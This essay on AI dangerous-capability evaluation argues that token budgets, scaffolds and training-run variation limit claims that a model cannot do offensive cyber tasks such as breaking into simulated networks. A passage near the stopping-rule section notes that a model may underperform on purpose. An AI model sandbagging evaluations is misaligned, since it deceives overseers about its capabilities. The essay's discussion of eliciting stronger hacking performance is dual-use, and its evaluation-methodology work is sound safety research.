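A larger test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 100 million, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Those ten attempts used at most a billion tokens in total. An evaluator who instead made 1,000 attempts with 25 million tokens each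 could have used 25 billion tokens, probably with no successes, and then reported an upper bound of 0.3% on the model's success rate.

A fixed token limit affects results most on long tasks. AISI compared the time each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it, for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot.

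A budget of 30 million tokens may not be extravagant. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons models now use more compute. They complete larger tasks, for which a person would also have charged more, and they spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Twenty hours of an expert's time costs far more than the tokens do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A serious attacker trying to break into a network would therefore have little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

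### From two hours to fourteen

Evaluators often summarize a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. METR usually reports the horizon for a 50% chance of success, while AISI prefers 80%.

To estimate a model's 80% time horizon, AISI first assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Its testers then run the model on all the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve in which the success rate falls as human completion time rises. The 80% time horizon is the completion time at which this curve crosses 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

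In the July study, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the estimated trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The direction of this result is more certain than the 14-hour figure. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the curve crosses 80% at a length greater than that of any task in the suite. AISI also said in May that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons.

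Evidence from outside AISI supports this. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget rose from 2 million to 10 million.

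The difficulty of a task for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human, so a sevenfold longer horizon need not mean a sevenfold gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AISI's tasks behave like METR's, the step from 2 hours to 14 is a real difference in difficulty, because both lengths are above 30 minutes.

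### Where more tokens stop helping

More compute does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical account of much of AISI's work, so their results are not independent of the July study. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one.

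For each benchmark, the team compared the score at the largest budget that evaluators usually allow with the score at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
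| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two rows show small gains, but evaluators already allow large budgets on these benchmarks, so there was less left to gain. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks and varied widely between models.

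On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual token budget is very small, and making it 600 times larger made almost no difference. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. A budget of 10 million tokens would be ample to support a claim that a model cannot reach a certain score on HealthBench with this scaffold.

According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent fixing a program can run the tests, see an error message and try something else, but an agent writing medical advice gets no such signal and can keep revising its answer without learning whether it has improved. The experiment with Humanity's Last Exam supports this. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it did not.

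Feedback cannot fully explain the HealthBench result, though. In half of the runs, the testers told the model its score after each answer, and the larger budget still added only about half a point. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the medical knowledge, that the automated grader may be unable to recognize better answers, or that the scaffold may be poorly suited to the task. A flat curve also shows the effect of only one way of using tokens. Splitting the same HealthBench budget across ten shorter runs raised the share of cases with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%.

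For dangerous capabilities, the effect of extra effort depends heavily on how quickly the agent gets feedback. An agent trying to break into a network learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, while someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to learn that a step has failed. Scores on hacking tasks therefore seem likely to keep rising as the agent uses more tokens. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the scores of all ten tested models were indeed still rising at 50 million tokens.

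Where curves do keep rising, they tend to rise more and more slowly. In AISI's March study, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain required twice the added budget of the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems improved throughout, but later in that range they gained no more from each tenfold increase than they would have from starting ten times as many separate attempts and keeping the best result.

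Among runs with feedback, 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench had used up the full budget of 10 million tokens, compared with about 1% of the failures on SWE-Bench Pro, where the budget was 30 million. In nearly all the SWE-Bench Pro failures, the model had started to repeat itself. These failures are therefore much better evidence than those on Terminal-Bench that more tokens would not have helped with this scaffold.

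When an evaluator sees no successes, the capability curve is zero at every budget tested, so the evaluator can't tell from it whether a larger budget would produce any. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having levelled off if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget near the limit. By that rule, at 20 million tokens, any model's rate of completing The Last Ones would have levelled off at zero.

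Recording how far each attempt got helps here too. On The Last Ones, the number of steps Sonnet 4.5 completed levelled off well short of the end, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a limit of the model. That plateau is far better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 lacks the capability than any number of failures with a small budget. If the number of steps is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator has stopped too soon.

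### The budget as a dose

A drug's effect also depends on the dose, which the experimenter chooses. In a dose-finding trial, researchers give different doses to different groups of patients and plot the response against the dose. A model's ability depends on the budget in a similar way, and this makes it no less real than a drug's effect. More attempts at the same budget show little about what the model can do with a larger one, just as giving a thousand patients 10 milligrams of a drug shows a lot about that dose but very little about the effect of 500 milligrams.

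The evaluator's trial is in some ways easier than a drug trial. The evaluator can assign budgets to attempts at random, and can use the point at which an agent succeeded in one long run to infer what would have happened with any smaller budget. A doctor can't tell from a patient's response to 500 milligrams of a drug how the patient would have responded to 10. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents' ability, METR cautions that inferring results for smaller budgets from a long run works only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how long it expects to work. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and agents may too. METR recommends telling the agent its budget, in which case each budget needs its own runs.

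Capability tests differ from drug trials in how their results are used. Drug researchers settle on a dose, print it on the label and expect doctors to prescribe it, so their conclusions only have to hold for that dose. An evaluator doesn't recommend a level of effort. The people who use the model later will decide how much effort to make, and those who most want the dangerous capability have a reason to make more than the evaluator did. Saying without qualification that a model lacks a capability is therefore like saying that a medicine does nothing at any dose, which no trial of the recommended dose could support.

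The range of drug doses worth testing is fairly narrow because high doses eventually harm the patient. Token budgets have no such limit, although at some point the money is better spent elsewhere. The security company Irregular, AISI's partner in the March study, suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for an evaluator to use. But if no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is infinite at every budget, so the results don't show which budget that is.

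### Can the claim name its budget?

An evaluator could reply that the claim does not have to cover every budget. "This model cannot break into the network with 50 million tokens per attempt" is a precise claim that the test checks directly.

METR's note treats a model's score as a function of expenditure, *s*(*x*), and one of its measures is the smallest expenditure that reaches a target score. An unqualified claim of inability means that no expenditure would reach the target, while the limited claim means only that reaching it takes more than 50 million tokens. METR considers a single score sufficient if the curve levels off at a fairly low expenditure. The two claims then mean almost the same thing in practice, but they can differ greatly if the curve keeps rising.

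The limited claim is better because it is honest and easy to check, but its usefulness for release decisions depends on what users can afford. Stanford CS224R (2026), a university course on reinforcement learning, contrasts safety evaluations, which typically cost less than $100, with the $10 million a state could easily spend. That is a factor of 100,000, or almost 17 doublings. If each doubling raises the success rate, even a few could matter. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes reporting performance against compute and revising developers' safety frameworks to allow for realistic heavy use.

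A $100 limit is already too low for some tests. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, so a $100 limit would have stopped at least half of them before they finished.

Falling prices weaken the limited claim. At the prices AISI paid in March 2026, $10 covered an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold, the same $10 will cover a limit of about 500 million. A claim stated in tokens will still be true but will cover a smaller part of what users can afford, while a claim stated in dollars will lose its support because nobody tested the model with 500 million tokens. The evaluator has to test attempts that cost $10,000 today to cover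 someone who would pay $1,000 for an attempt at any time before prices fall tenfold.

But prices do not fall equally for every model. METR quotes the finding that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper, while the best available performance keeps requiring higher spending. Much of the fall comes from newer models doing the same work for less, which does not make an old checkpoint cheaper to run. A company that serves a model only through its own API can also keep the price up, limit how much each customer spends or withdraw the model. For such a model, a stated budget can be a reasonable basis for a decision if the company enforces it.

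Nobody can enforce a spending limit on a model whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy and run it for as long as they like on hardware that gets cheaper every year. In July 2026, AISI found that the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. A spending limit on a closed model therefore keeps its level of capability out of reach only for months, even if the claim about the closed model remains correct.

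Evaluators also can't reuse last year's budget for a new model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk nonprofit MIRI, finds that the largest budget a model can use productively has grown over time. In AISI's March study, larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may once have been enough to show what a model could do, but it now ends the test while a frontier model is still making progress. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

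## Should scaffolds count as the replicates?

A larger budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. If the scaffold has no tool for connecting to other computers, the agent will not break into a network however many tokens it spends. An evaluator who makes all 1,000 attempts with one scaffold has tried only one way of using the model, and future users will have their own scaffolds. The elicitation claim covers every way of eliciting the checkpoint's performance, so it seems natural to count scaffolds instead of attempts.

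### Why one scaffold is not enough

A model can often do with one scaffold what it failed to do with another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The model solved 32 tasks (82.1%) with each scaffold, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It therefore failed seven tasks with each scaffold and must have solved six of those seven with the other. Chance variation between attempts may explain some of these reversals.

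Adding tasks does not make up for a shortage of scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how reliably nine benchmarks rank models when the scaffold is not supposed to matter. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

*M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*)).

*M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variance from some models doing relatively better on certain tasks, *S* is the variance from some doing relatively better with certain scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, *t*, grows, *T*/*t* and *E*/(*ts*) shrink towards zero, but *S*/*s* stays the same. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. They would add no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

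Evaluators also cannot test scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers cannot predict every way people will use their models, citing a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025. *The Elicitation Game* notes that testers have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release.

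Suppose an evaluator could draw ten independently built scaffolds at random from all those that users will ever try. If the model fails the whole test with every one, the zero-success bound is 25.9%, so the model could still succeed with about a quarter of that population. This bound is loose, but with a single scaffold it would be 95%. On this view, 100 attempts with each of ten scaffolds are much better evidence than 1,000 attempts with one.

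### What happens when only the scaffold changes

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated that some improvements made after training helped as much as using 10 to 100 times the training compute. More recent experiments measure the effect of the scaffold on much more capable models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds on five models, using 139 GAIA questions and three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes the model write a plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Those figures exclude attempts that hit a fault in the provider's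 software. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the largest gap between scaffolds from 28 points to 14.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between scaffolds once the faulty attempts were excluded. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. Starace switched reasoning mode off for every model, so the gaps might be different in normal use. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so it is hard to tell whether the loop or the tools caused the difference. This hardly matters for a claim that a model can't do something, because users choose the tools as well.

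In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) held one model constant for each of four benchmarks and ran it with five ready-made scaffolds. The table shows the scores in per cent, averaged over three rounds.

| Scaffold | OfficeQA (company documents) | BrowseComp-Plus (research) | Terminal-Bench (command line) | GAIA (general assistance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 72.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | 46.9 |
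| Goose | 50.5 | 61.5 | 43.4 | 20.7 |
| OpenHands | 71.3 | 65.7 | 39.3 | 50.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 73.4 | 70.1 | 36.4 | 17.2 |
| Terminus 2 | 68.7 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 20.2 |

OpenCode was the best scaffold on Terminal-Bench and the worst on BrowseComp-Plus, while mini-SWE-agent was the best on two benchmarks and the worst on GAIA. A scaffold that an evaluator picks because it did well on one kind of task may therefore do poorly on another.

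Users can change more than the scaffold. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tried five ways of improving one open model at hacking exercises. They let it make more attempts and take more steps per attempt, had it rewrite its own prompts and workflow, and fine-tuned it on its own successes. With only eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, they achieved a relative improvement of more than 40% on one set of exercises. Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, which a claim about the original weights does not strictly cover. But anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so its evaluators should test fine-tuned copies too.

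Some changes of scaffold make little difference. METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, would give longer time horizons than its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In METR's resampled results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standard scaffold. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex have less of an advantage on its tasks because they are designed for work with a human user, and its tests don't include one.

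Small comparisons can exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reported that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, which is a difference of four of the 15 tasks. Chance alone could shift a score by about two tasks. The larger experiments leave little doubt that scaffolds affect scores, but whether scaffolds can serve as replicates depends on how the evaluator obtained them.

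### Which scaffolds belong to the population?

The 25.9% bound requires a random sample from a defined population, and nobody has a list of scaffolds to sample from. Hardy and colleagues treat their scaffolds as examples of the systems currently used to evaluate and run agents. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but an attacker's private scaffold, or one built next year, may be quite different.

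It is unclear what counts as one scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One team submitted a scaffold under the same name and with the same model three times, and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. A researcher could count these as three scaffolds or as one that its developers kept improving.

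The population of scaffolds also needs a limit. A scaffold could contain a finished program that breaks into the network, so that the model only has to run it. If such scaffolds count, almost no claim that a model lacks a capability is true. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only improvements that need neither outside knowledge nor a stronger model, since otherwise it would be unclear how much the tested model had contributed. But real attackers can use both, so this rule limits the claim to what the model can do without that help.

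Even a fairly large collection of scaffolds may contain few independent ones. In March 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Palisade approached nine startups that specialize in offensive AI. None accepted, though another startup volunteered. Seven agents entered the first competition. Palisade ran two of them, and two of the seven used Claude Code.

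In the second competition, four agents faced 62 challenges. Palisade ran three of them, and those three solved five, three and two challenges. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its software to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Treating those three agents as independent replicates would count the same missing feature three times.

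An evaluator can adjust the zero-success bound for such overlap. If ten scaffolds come from three teams, and each team's scaffolds always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only three independent results and the bound rises from 25.9% to 63%. In practice, a team's scaffolds will be only partly alike, and teams borrow from one another. For example, METR describes Codex as a simple loop similar to ReAct, so failures with both would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than failures with two unrelated designs.

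### The average and the best

Even a perfect random sample of scaffolds would estimate the model's average success rate, but the elicitation claim is about the maximum, because it is false if a single scaffold works. Suppose 100 scaffolds exist for breaking into a certain network, and the model never succeeds with 99 of them but succeeds 80% of the time with the last. The average success rate is 0.8%, but the maximum is 80%.

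An evaluator who draws ten of these scaffolds at random has a 90% chance of missing the one that works. The evaluator would have to test 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of including it. The 25.9% bound is still correct, but it cannot rule out a working scaffold.

Random-effects statistics, which treat the tested scaffolds as draws from a larger population, have the same limitation. They estimate the population's average and spread, which here are 0.8% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the evaluator assumed that success rates followed a bell curve, a scaffold with a rate of 80% would be about ten standard deviations above the average and seem practically impossible. Hardy and colleagues also assume bell curves, though on a different scale, because they want to know how models compare across typical scaffolds. An evaluator can learn very little about the far end of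 the distribution from a few ordinary scaffolds.

Palisade's second competition shows the same contrast. The best agent, from the startup that had volunteered, solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while the average over the four agents was 7.5. Without the startup's agent, the best result would have been five. The teams may have used different models, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole difference.

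Users also do not choose scaffolds at random. Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it. If one person publishes a scaffold that works, its share of the population may soon be much larger than 1%. To learn how a model will perform in typical use, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing only with the scaffold that people will actually use. To learn the most it can do, they recommend trying several and taking the best score.

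### Searching instead of sampling

A defender of scaffold testing can accept all this and argue that the evaluator should search deliberately for the strongest scaffold instead of sampling at random. Such a search puts more effort into promising designs and uses each failure to improve the next design.

An automated search can find much better scaffolds for the same model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent two simple tools and had it rewrite its own scaffold over 80 rounds, while the weights of its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. The program archived earlier versions so that later rounds could build on any of them. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports faster searches, which take a few hours and produce scaffolds that beat hand-built ones on Terminal-Bench.

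A search can also miss a better scaffold that already exists. In 180 runs, Ursekar and colleagues had five recent models improve deliberately simple scaffolds. On OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the most successful combination of model and coding tool produced scaffolds that beat all five ready-made ones on average. But it reached only about 45% on Terminal-Bench, where unmodified OpenCode scored 61%, and 45% on GAIA, where OpenHands scored 51%. An evaluator should therefore start from the best scaffolds available.

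On GAIA, the searches captured 31% of the possible improvement on average when they started from a scaffold that did not work at all, but only 2% when they started from one that scored 60%. The second result may mean that the model was close to its limit or that the searchers had run out of ideas, and the evaluator cannot tell which from one stalled search.

Repeating the search helps distinguish the two. Three runs with the same settings sometimes gave very different results. For example, when GPT-5.6 Terra searched for better OfficeQA scaffolds using Codex, its average gain was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.15. This variation is a good reason to replicate elicitation teams instead of scaffolds. An attacker will probably search too, so a team with a stated amount of time and money resembles an attacker much more closely than a single finished scaffold. If ten independent teams all fail,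 the 25.9% bound applies to teams that make a similar effort, provided the ten are a fair sample of such teams. The bound does not apply to the scaffolds within one search, because each builds on the ones before it.

Searching for a better scaffold is harder when every attempt fails, because the evaluator can't tell which design is better if they all score zero. The evaluator can search on easier tasks of the same kind and then try the best scaffolds on the dangerous one, but the improvement may not carry over fully. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues' program developed on SWE-bench raised the score on another coding benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The one it developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

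The evaluator should also retest the best-scoring scaffold on new tasks, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to favour lucky ones. In 115 of the 162 runs that Ursekar and colleagues could compare, the final scaffold's score on new tasks was lower than the best score during the search. An inflated score does not make an inability claim unsafe, but it can lead the evaluator to spend the remaining effort on the wrong scaffold.

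### When to stop and how much margin to leave

No search can try everything, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do, but acknowledges there is no clear boundary. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. If the concern is a group with $100,000 and three months, the evaluator would search for at least that long and spend at least that much.

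A search that stops as soon as the score no longer improves can stop too early. The best scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' search descended from two versions that had scored worse than their predecessors, so discarding every lower-scoring version would have eliminated the line that led to it.

Before stopping, the evaluator should also check what kinds of failure remain. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to fix obvious faults and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. Such faults can be serious. In a review of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, AISI found that one model did little except refuse in about 30% of its attempts. A model may also underperform on purpose, and no choice of replicate corrects for that.

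A safety margin allows for scaffolds that the search did not find. Suppose the best scaffold gets a model through 8 of the 30 steps needed to break into a network, and new scaffolds over the past year added at most 6 steps to what an older, frozen checkpoint could do. The evaluator might double this and allow for 12 more steps in the coming year. The model would then reach step 20 at most, so the evaluator could claim that it will remain unable to finish for a year.

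The claim depends on the assumption that later scaffolds will improve this checkpoint's performance on this task by no more than the margin while the claim is in force. METR makes a similar assumption about future models in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the growth of time horizons aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but it could not rule out a sudden break in them.

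We have little evidence on which to base such a trend for scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues compared many scaffolds but did not have enough data over time to say how fast scaffolds improve or how much more they can improve. The pace may also be increasing. Ursekar and colleagues tested successive versions of Claude and GPT released over eight months, and the latest were clearly better than the earliest at improving scaffolds. A margin based on last year's progress may therefore be too small for next year's, even though the tested checkpoint does not change.

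Because the checkpoint does not change, the evaluator can keep a copy and test the assumption. If the best new scaffolds add three steps in the first six months, the 12-step margin still looks safe, but if they add ten, the evaluator should withdraw the claim before the year is over.

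## Should training runs count as the replicates?

A safety margin for better scaffolds protects a claim about one checkpoint, but not a claim about the next one. If the developer reruns the same training recipe with a new seed, the new model may break into the network that the first model failed to breach in 1,000 attempts. Estimating how likely that is requires training and testing more than one model, which costs far more than building another scaffold.

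### A recipe or a released model

Some decisions depend on what a training recipe tends to produce. A developer may want to skip an expensive test because an earlier model from the same recipe failed it. A regulator may want to exempt every model below a certain size. A laboratory may publish its data and code, which lets anyone with enough computing power train another model from the same recipe. These decisions rest on claims about training outcomes, so the training run is the replicate. If a single run produces a model that fails the test, up to 95% of runs could still produce one that passes, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs, all producing models that fail, to bring that limit below 5%.

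The case against counting runs is that when a developer releases one checkpoint, every user sends prompts to that set of weights. If another model trained with the same recipe could break into the network, it would refute the claim about the recipe, but it wouldn't help an attacker who can't get access to it. Training it would also take money that the evaluator could have spent on better elicitation of the model people will use.

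Sibling models from other training runs can be misleading if the developer picks among them. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one with the highest scores, failures by the other nine are poor evidence about the released model, because the developer chose it for outscoring them.

For a decision about releasing one checkpoint, the case against counting training runs as the replicates is stronger than the case for it. The case against fails when someone wants to apply a result from one checkpoint to another. The risk of doing that depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ.

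### Runs that either learn a skill or don't

Researchers have long argued about "emergent" capabilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Some think each capability requires a certain size of model. Others think the jump is an illusion created by pass/fail scoring, which hides gradual progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually train only one model of each size, and they train hundreds themselves.

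In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The smallest models always failed. At many of the larger sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs grew mostly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably have seen only the switch. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so pass/fail scoring had not created them.

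Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

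When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. When the questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every model scored around 25% or better. Larger models, with 1.5 billion weights, did not split at 10%, but they did at lower percentages. The larger size therefore seems to have lowered the threshold without removing it. The difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger models were trained for five passes over the data and the smaller ones for two.

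A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the questions right, so a score near zero means that the model was not giving valid answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low-scoring group to a failure to learn the multiple-choice format. Some of those models may have known some of the answers, and a better prompt might have drawn them out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that chance affects whether a model learns a format than that chance affects what a model knows.

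One failed run near such a threshold can mislead. Suppose that 20% of a recipe's runs learn a skill at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large size. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, and would then naturally conclude that the skill requires a large model, even though one in five small models learns it. There is also a 10% chance that the small model succeeds and the medium one fails, which would surprise anyone who expected a fixed threshold.

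More attempts with the same models would not correct the mistake, because nearly all the variation is between runs. Averaging several runs can also be misleading. If half the runs score 0% and half score 80%, the average is 40%, but no run scores near that, and the models that score 80% are the ones to worry about.

The developer might not notice the split during training either. Developers usually follow the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Across 80 of the Qwen runs, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, although the MMLU results split into two groups.

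Better training data does not always make runs give the same result. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one. In one set of 80 runs, most models always applied the correct rule to new sentences, but some always applied the wrong one. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all the supporting sentences in the training data favoured the correct one.

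### Why some runs learn late or never

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the randomness to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on when it chooses the next one. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size.

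In one of their tests, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that had already appeared once. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others had not by the end of training. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned it faster on average.

The skill appeared abruptly between two consecutive saved checkpoints, which the team compared. In the later one, several attention heads (small units that each pick out certain earlier tokens) had learned useful patterns, such as finding the token to copy. The team then ran the earlier checkpoint with up to 16 of its heads forced to use the later checkpoint's patterns. This change alone gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability.

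A checkpoint that fails a test may therefore already have most of what the skill requires, and might have passed with slightly more training or a different seed. An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell a near miss from a model that is far from having the skill. The patching technique would not help, because it takes the missing patterns from a later checkpoint that has the skill.

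These are very simple skills, and the team mostly measured each one with a single prompt. Breaking into a network requires many skills, and nobody knows whether the random variation in learning each one accumulates or averages out. If a task needed five skills, and each run had an independent 80% chance of learning each one, only about a third of runs would learn all five. But a model that lacks one skill can often find a way around it, so the share of runs that could do the task might be much higher.

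### Similar averages, different answers

The same family of models looks much more consistent when researchers measure average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new training runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of the five sizes. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two runs were outliers, more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and both had spikes in their training loss.

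But models with the same average can get different questions right. The team compared the runs' answers using Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two sets of answers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they are identical. κ settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that would mean two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. If one run fails a particular question, another run with the same average may well get it right.

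Somewhat larger models show a similar contrast. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, a range of half a point. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the range was 1.6 points. In one of BLiMP's twelve categories, scores ranged from 58.5 to 66.5.

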